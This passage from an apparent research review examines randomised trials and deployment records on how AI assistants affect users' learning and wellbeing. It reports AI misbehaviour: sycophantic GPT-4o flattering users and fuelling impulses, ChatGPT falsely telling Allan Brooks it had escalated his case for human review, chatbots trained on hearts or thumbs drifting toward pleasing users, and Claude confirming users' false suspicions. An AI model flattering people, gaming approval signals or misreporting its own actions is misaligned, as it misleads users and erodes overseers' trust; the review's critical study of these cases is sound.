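Even scoring a user's forecast against a real outcome is safe only if the reply doesn't affect that outcome. Band and colleagues assume that it doesn't, which is reasonable for trivia. But suppose a runner asks about their chances of finishing a marathon. If an honest reply leaves them correctly believing that the chance is 60 percent, their average log score is −0.67. If the assistant instead talks them out of entering, they are 99 percent sure of not finishing, are right, and score −0.01, so the assistant has improved the score by making the runner give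 up.

The choice of questions matters too. If a developer tests readers on ten costs of a new tax and none of its benefits, an assistant can get a perfect score with a text that mentions only the costs. Every forecast would be calibrated, but the readers would probably end up opposing the tax.

Debate is the main proposal for questions without an answer key, because each side has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. But it relies on truth having an advantage in argument, and some evidence from AI judges suggests otherwise. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false background beliefs and let panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so mixing models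 may restore truth's advantage.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest another route, which is to use problems with known answers to train models to be easy to check, and hope the models remain so on other subjects. They didn't test whether this happens. Kenton and colleagues needed mathematics problems with known answers to tell that debate had kept their solver accurate. If they had trained it to argue about a tax, they could have seen whether the judge became more convinced, but not whether the judge was any better informed.

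## Randomised trials: what happens to people who use AI systems

Comparing users of an AI assistant with non-users can't show how the assistant affects people, because the two groups may already differ. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and struggling students may ask for more help. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets the assistant. A later difference between the groups is then an effect of that assignment, unless it arose by luck or because different kinds of people dropped out. The persuasion experiments were randomised trials that measured opinions. Other trials have measured exam results, loneliness and symptoms of depression, over periods from 15 minutes to a full semester.

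Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare results across different tests. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 3 points, which would move a student from the middle of the class past about 8 percent of their classmates. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect.

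### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI tutors with nearly a thousand high school students during mathematics practice. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second used GPT-4 through a plain chat interface, and a third used GPT-4 prompted to give hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

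| Compared with textbooks and notes | Grades during practice | Grades on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guarded tutor | +127% | About the same |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the exam effects to −0.19 SD for the plain chatbot, or about 5 points out of 100, and −0.01 SD for the guarded tutor. The guardrails removed the harm, but students who used the guarded tutor did no better on the exam than the control group, despite doing more than twice as well during practice. A developer who rewarded a tutor for practice grades would therefore have been rewarding something unrelated to learning.

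Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for the same effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

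| Last three problems, without AI | Had used AI | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First experiment: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment: skipped | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |

The second experiment is better. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but AI users could easily reach three by copying answers. This removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. In the second, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a short test before the practice, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. The 95 percent interval for this smaller effect is −0.36 to −0.03 SD. Payment didn't depend on right answers in either experiment, so some people may have stopped trying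 because they no longer had AI help, and might have tried harder in an exam that mattered to them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports. The AI group didn't finish the learning task significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower (about 0.74 SD) on a later test without AI. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

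Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI tools, and about 70 percent of those students did. All the students then took a short test without AI. A week later they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

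| Effect of being allowed to use AI | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, without AI | +7.2 points (0.28 SD) | +3.9 points (0.21 SD) |
| Essay quality | +0.34 SD, with AI available | +0.24 SD, without AI |
| Self-assessed knowledge (0–10) | −0.10 | +0.22 (could be chance) |

The gains a week later are uncertain. If AI access had no effect, a difference in test scores at least this large would still arise about 7 percent of the time. The same-day gain is less likely to be luck, but students in the AI group broke the rules more often during that test. When the researchers left out everyone who admitted to this, the effect fell to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

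The tasks may explain why the results differ. In the fraction experiments, the assistant could do exactly what the final problems tested. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test covered the subject matter, and students had a fixed amount of time to learn it. Those with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and 4 points more reading and searching. In ordinary homework, a student who saves half an hour can spend it on something other than the subject.

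### Asking for answers or explanations

How people use an assistant seems to matter in all of these trials. In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints and 89 percent for those who hadn't used the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but that test had only three easy questions and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who didn't use it may already have been better at fractions.

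Contractor and Reyes read their students' ChatGPT conversations and made a similar comparison. Essays by students who had AI do the work for them were rated 1.50 SD above the control group's on the first day and 0.14 SD below a week later. Only 9 percent of AI users, or about six students, were in this group.

Trials that randomise the kind of help provide stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that gave learners the same AI tool and steered some of them towards using it to learn, for example with written guidance, a requirement to take notes or a prompt that withheld answers. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one exception, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chat but didn't improve their exam results. In the other, students whose tutor guided them step by step through a programming exercise knew no more afterwards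 than students who used ordinary ChatGPT.

### Tutors and whole courses

Averaged over many studies, AI has a positive effect on learning. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomised trials that compared students who had and had not used AI on a test they took unaided. The pooled effect was 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. A trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone tested the use of Google's Gemini in half of the weekly lessons. After eight weeks, the classes with Gemini were 0.26 SD ahead. In a Nigerian trial with 759 secondary school students, sessions with a chatbot improved English scores by 0.24 SD. The effect varies widely, however. Among 95 undergraduates who reviewed construction engineering, AI produced a gain of 0.86 SD with a structured set of prompts and 0.09 SD without them.

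In the largest university trial, instructors decided what the AI should do. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, worked with 55 classes and 7,200 students over three semesters. They randomly assigned classes to introduce AI immediately or a term later. The instructors built tools including practice tutors, role-play sessions with simulated clients, and coaches that asked questions. To measure learning, Li and colleagues calculated how much each class's results on exams without AI had changed from earlier terms, then compared the changes between the two groups.

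Exam results rose by 0.32 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The interval is wide because the researchers randomised classes, not individual students, and had usable exam data from only 44 class-terms. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students, and contrast it with the harm in trials that imposed a standard tool. But their trial didn't test this explanation, because none of its classes received a standard tool. The instructors also had technical help and a reason to rethink their courses, which might have improved the teaching even without AI.

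In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people took a practice test for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (interval 4.1 to 8.2). The 6.2-point difference is between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27.

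On average, students gained 0.6 points less with AI tutors than with human tutors. The researchers call the two equivalent because they had decided in advance to treat any difference below 4.1 points as unimportant. That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the whole benefit of AI tutoring, but the data support a narrower one, since the 90 percent interval runs from 2.2 points worse to 1.0 point better. Separate tests established equivalence for the mathematics questions but not for the verbal ones. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session in computing, against a market rate of 75 dollars an hour for a human tutor. Students took the final test straight after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

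### Whether students noticed the difference

Two trials suggest that a developer can't replace an exam by asking students how much an assistant taught them. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, students who had used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't believe they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded tutor thought they had done better than they had. At Middlebury, AI access raised test scores but didn't change students' estimates of their own knowledge.

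Experience with AI may improve people's judgement of how much it helps them. After the second test at Middlebury, students who had been without AI estimated that access would have raised their score by 25.5 percentage points on average. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. But an average can be accurate even if most individual estimates are wrong, so this result doesn't show that an individual user's thumbs-up is reliable.

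At the 19 universities, 16 times as many survey respondents in the AI classes said the AI aids had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Yet course evaluations were no higher than in the classes without AI (estimated difference −0.11 SD, interval −0.31 to 0.10). The survey asked only students who had used the aids, and 59 percent of those invited didn't reply. The evaluations allowed a comparison with students who had no AI, but a company that relied on them would have missed a substantial improvement in learning.

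Experts' opinions don't replace a test either. In the GRE study, 51 human tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and preferred the ones from Anthropic's models. But among the quarter of students with the highest starting mathematics scores, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's Gemini models. Northcutt and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

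### Weeks of conversation with a chatbot

Trials on wellbeing can't use exam scores, so they mostly rely on what participants report about themselves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. It randomised whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive the chatbot's voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

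The assigned conditions made only modest differences. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, a finding that is often quoted. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none.

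Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding more of the pattern makes the behaviour stronger. In trials with 3,532 people in total, some lasting a month, moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and created the most attachment. Extensive use brought no discernible benefit to people's emotional or social health. A developer who adjusted this behaviour according to how much people liked the model would therefore end up near the setting that also created the most attachment.

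People may also take an assistant's advice without gaining from it. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's. This shows that a high rate of following advice is weak evidence that the advice helps. The advice may still have been useful, because a chat about hobbies may itself cheer people up, and good career advice can take years to have an effect.

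Two trials varied sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, the flattering model made participants less willing to repair things, but they also said they were more willing to use it again, so it would have been better at keeping them as customers. Cheng and colleagues measured all of this right after the conversation, while Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) extended the period to three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. As the title indicates, interaction with other people, who don't agree so readily, suffered by comparison. Like Kirk and colleagues, Ibrahim and Hafner's team found little sign of a change in broader psychological wellbeing.

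Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out some general weaknesses of such trials. Participants have to talk to a model on a schedule, many leave before the end, and those who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently. Volunteers who talk to a companion bot for five minutes a night because a study requires it may also differ from the people most at risk, such as those who talk to one for four hours every night.

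### Two weeks without AI assistants

Taking an assistant away from people who already use it avoids some of these problems, because they formed the habit themselves. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Eighty-four percent of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

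| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (SD) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 |

The reported probabilities imply 95 percent intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 for the first loneliness figure and −0.30 to −0.03 for the second. These intervals overlap too much to show that the effect grew. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the two figures differently, the first from several surveys during the two weeks and the second from one survey afterwards. They found no significant effect on emotional state or general psychological wellbeing at either time.

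Their explanation is that an assistant replaces small exchanges with other people. Someone who would have asked a parent for a recipe or a colleague for ideas asks ChatGPT instead, and misses the conversation that would have come with the answer. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7 percent of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9.2 percent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which might follow from giving up almost any screen activity.

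The effect was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, as one would expect if habits build up over time. But it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. If the assistant crowds out human contact, its heaviest users should have the most to regain, so the second result is some evidence against that explanation.

Dropout is the most serious concern. The final survey was completed by 86 percent of the two-week group but only 74 percent of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, their departure alone could produce a gap in loneliness between the groups. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured. Roughly 440 people answered the follow-up.

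Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up may expect to feel better for it. Those who stayed away from AI for two weeks received an 80 dollar bonus, compared with less than 6 dollars for the single day. Only 81 percent of those who finished in the two-week group complied fully, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than that of complete abstinence. Everyone in the study was willing to go without AI for 40 dollars a week, so the sample may not have included the people most attached to it.

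### Trials that found a benefit

The clearest benefit to mental health comes from a chatbot built as treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a language model they had fine-tuned on therapy conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, an effect of more than 0.8 SD. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot, and the advantage was still there at eight weeks. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

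The waiting list makes the result hard to interpret. People on it improved by 2.6 points without treatment, compared with 6.1 points for Therabot users, so a study with no control group would have overstated the chatbot's effect. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing and may put off other efforts to get better, while people given a new treatment expect it to work and report accordingly. The trial therefore supports the claim that Therabot is better than waiting, which is the real alternative for many people who can't get a therapist. To find out whether the therapeutic training matters, researchers would have to compare Therabot with an ordinary chatbot used for the same number of hours. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, so the results don't show how well an unsupervised app would work.

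Effects in healthy people are much smaller. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, with university students. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester as students made friends, but it fell slightly faster in the group with the app. The standardised effect was −0.03, which is too small for a student to notice. The app encouraged students to do things such as express gratitude to someone, and the researchers think this contact with other people produced part of the gain.

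*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a chatbot that pretended to be human, with a person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. The chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as the person did. This is compatible with the deactivation experiment, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely for the evening even if a habit of such conversations leaves them with fewer people to talk to. A company that asked about loneliness only at the end of each chat would measure the relief and miss the longer-term effect.

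### Products, prompts and training objectives

Most of these trials can't show what would happen if a developer changed the reward. Bastani and colleagues compared prompts on the same model, Li and colleagues compared courses, and Zhao and colleagues compared people with and without AI. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's behaviour directly, but with an adjustable setting rather than by training it towards an outcome. None of them trained one model on ratings and another on later benefit, then followed up the people who used each. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues did compare how two kinds of training affected people, but over five minutes and with imaginary purchases.

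Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, came close for one part of a tutor. For five months, students at ten high schools in Taipei learned the programming language Python on a platform with a chatbot. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot. Half solved practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and for the other half an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty in three steps:

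1. It estimates the student's starting level, highest attainable level and speed of learning from their attempts at earlier problems and their conversations with the chatbot.
2. It simulates many possible sequences of problems and predicts how well the student would perform after each.
3. It picks the sequence with the best predicted performance, gives the student the first problem in it, and starts again once the student has solved that problem.

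The algorithm's target is therefore a prediction of the student's skill. On a written exam without devices, the algorithm group scored 0.15 SD higher than the comparison group (interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Complete beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The two groups in the trial solved about the same number of problems, but the algorithm group spent longer on them and asked the chatbot for explanations more often. Longer use accompanied more learning, as in Shirali's example of the student who needs more time with a tutor.

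Chung and colleagues equate the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling, but this conversion uses rates of progress on general tests and is of little use for interpreting an exam on one course. They also excluded about a quarter of the 1,047 participating students, for reasons including dropout and suspected cheating, though dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups. Because the fixed order didn't adapt to students, the trial can't separate the benefit of aiming at skill from the benefit of adapting at all. An algorithm that adapted to keep students happy would have been a more informative comparison.

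In a smaller trial, a trained system's advantage with simulated students did not carry over to real ones. Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, trained a program to choose among 20 teaching prompts for a tutor, depending on the subject. Its reward came from a language model that checked each conversation for 14 features of good teaching. With simulated students, the program scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the tutoring company's existing prompt. When the researchers randomly assigned 359 Dutch high school students to the program or the company's prompt, the program scored 0.565 and the company's prompt scored 0.569.

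The researchers also counted how many conversations led students to start a practice exercise. When the program used the prompt it rated highest, 19.1 percent did, compared with 19.6 percent with the company's prompt. When it sampled among several prompts, 28.1 percent did, but the increase could be due to chance. Conversations that led to an exercise had slightly higher teaching scores, but students' motivation may explain both.

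A direct test of training objectives would need many more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size, a simple two-group trial needs about

people per group = 15.7 / (effect in SD)²

A trial needs 174 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, about 700 for 0.15 SD, and 1,570 for 0.1 SD, the size of the loneliness effect. If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial looking for a 0.1 SD effect has to start with about 1,960 per group. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compared seven versions of their tutor on simulated students. With the same dropout rate, they would have needed almost 14,000 real students to detect a difference of 0.1 SD between any two versions.

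## Records of deployed systems

Recruiting 14,000 people for a trial would be a huge undertaking, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Companies also run randomised tests on their users. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results, usually using data the product already records, such as clicks, messages and return visits. Some companies also turn these records into rewards for training.

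### Rewarding longer chats and hearts

An early example comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether a user kept talking after a reply. The chatbot then wrote several replies for each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30 percent. As Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows, longer sessions may mean only that the chatbot is harder to stop using. Retention is somewhat better evidence that users benefit, but it suggests only that they expect some gain from a visit, however small.

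Meta tried a signal that looks more like approval. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a reply and give it a heart, called a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs-up clicks because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but people who were already enthusiastic may still be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

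They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
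| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger one, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. They also contained more goodbyes, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the largest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye several times in a row. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

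The helpfulness score fell 16 percent and safety scores also fell, so Han and colleagues are generous in summarising the result as a gain in hearts that maintained helpfulness and safety. The gain in hearts was 9.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the test assigned users to versions and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

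The feedback is also very sparse. The largest gain was 280 extra hearts per million replies, but training changed the tone of replies for everyone, including people who never leave a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it to approve new models only alongside separate checks.

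### Learning from the next message

A follow-up such as "shorter, please" identifies what was wrong with a reply, which gives a developer more detail than a heart reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5 percent of users' messages repeated a request with feedback or clarification, and only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of messages were requests with feedback.

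Their first method turns a complaint into a training example:

1. The model reads its reply and the user's follow-up, and writes an improved reply.
2. A reward model compares the two, and the researchers discard the pair if the new reply scores lower.
3. Training makes the new reply more likely and the old one less likely. The model also receives a summary of that user's preferences, written from earlier conversations.

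The second method is for requests without a follow-up. The model writes 64 replies, a reward model scores them using the user's preferences, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a training pair. Both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following over the alternatives the researchers tried.

Training on follow-ups has a weakness when the user is wrong. If a student responds to a correct answer of 75 with "no, I got 72", the improved reply may say 72. The only safeguard is the reward model, which has to recognise the student's mistake. Jin and colleagues also tested the first method on mathematics, where average accuracy rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent across four benchmarks. However, the users in that test were simulated and pointed to steps that human experts had already marked as wrong, whereas a student who needs help usually can't identify the wrong steps.

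The experiment was also further from real use than its title suggests. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers kept the users' messages but had a Llama model write new replies to fit around them, so each complaint was originally about a different reply. In a live product, the complaints would match the replies, but the company would still learn only about problems that users notice before they close the chat.

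### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's whole review process missed a problem that users noticed within days of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. By the company's account, it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

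The company then reviewed the combined model in four ways.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff talking to the model at length | Some said it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
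| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't asked the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style. The update had good metrics, but a few experienced people had doubts about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

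The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same signal as the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should get more of them in a trial, whether or not it helps users. The results could confirm that training had worked, but were weak evidence that the reward was good.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it on Friday. ChatGPT began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

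OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time, a statement that the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

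OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. Meta's experiment is better evidence on that point because its versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its review, planned an optional early-testing phase for users, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In August 2025, it wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe either change.

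Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o didn't eliminate its flattery. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it in February 2026. OpenAI had meant to retire it in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers after users protested. A company that follows its users' wishes may therefore find it hard to remove sycophancy even after recognising it as a fault.

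### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, after the update was removed, ChatGPT told a Canadian user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Over several weeks it also told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and it encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to warn the US National Security Agency. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages in it.

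A transcript is very good evidence of what a model wrote and whether it was true. When Brooks realised that he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter and had manually triggered a review. A few hours later, it said the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether an automatic system has done so, which makes these claims false regardless of how they affected Brooks.

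Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which at first told him how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. In a second reply, the team explained that chatbots can make things up and suggested clicking thumbs-down on problematic answers. A thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so it can't show that a month of conversation did harm. Brooks would also have had little reason to click it while he still believed what he was reading.

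The transcript can't show how Brooks would have fared without ChatGPT, or with a more sceptical assistant. Brooks and ChatGPT influenced each other's messages, so the text alone doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't cover his sleep, his work or the people he talked to. The case became known because it went badly. Many people may have had a similar exchange and lost interest after ten minutes, without anyone writing about them.

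Reporters at *The New York Times*, which first told Brooks's story, gave sections of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and both continued it much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that the behaviour didn't depend on one company's training, at least once a conversation was well under way. But when Brooks described his discoveries to Gemini in a new chat, it responded that they were almost certainly false, and he began to doubt ChatGPT. A long history of agreement may make further agreement more likely, and tests with one or two turns would miss such an effect.

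### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often three risks arise, which they call forms of "disempowerment potential". The user might come to believe something false, hand moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

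To protect users' privacy, language models, not people, read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one rated each remaining conversation as showing no, mild, moderate or severe risk, and summarized groups of similar conversations.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
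| Signs that the user took an action and regretted it | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% |

Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. For an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe risks occurred in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development.

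Most often, a user with a suspicion or a grand idea asked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Claude seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was being stalked. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

These rates are rough. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". Small errors also matter more when events are rare. If the system wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. Undercounting is also likely, because the first filter missed about a tenth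 of the relevant conversations and the researchers couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next.

To measure the trend over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have had fewer reasons to rate ordinary conversations as the models made fewer basic mistakes, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations among those rated.

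In the same data, conversations with each of the three risks had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. The share was well below average when the user expressed regret. Training on these ratings could therefore reinforce harm that users don't recognise, even though it would penalise the harm they do. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. But it agrees with Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments, in which flattering answers got higher ratings.

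Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the reply that the reward model scored highest. Picking from more replies neither raised nor lowered the share that took over, so the reward model didn't reproduce the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or correct the problem.

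### What companies aim for and what they measure

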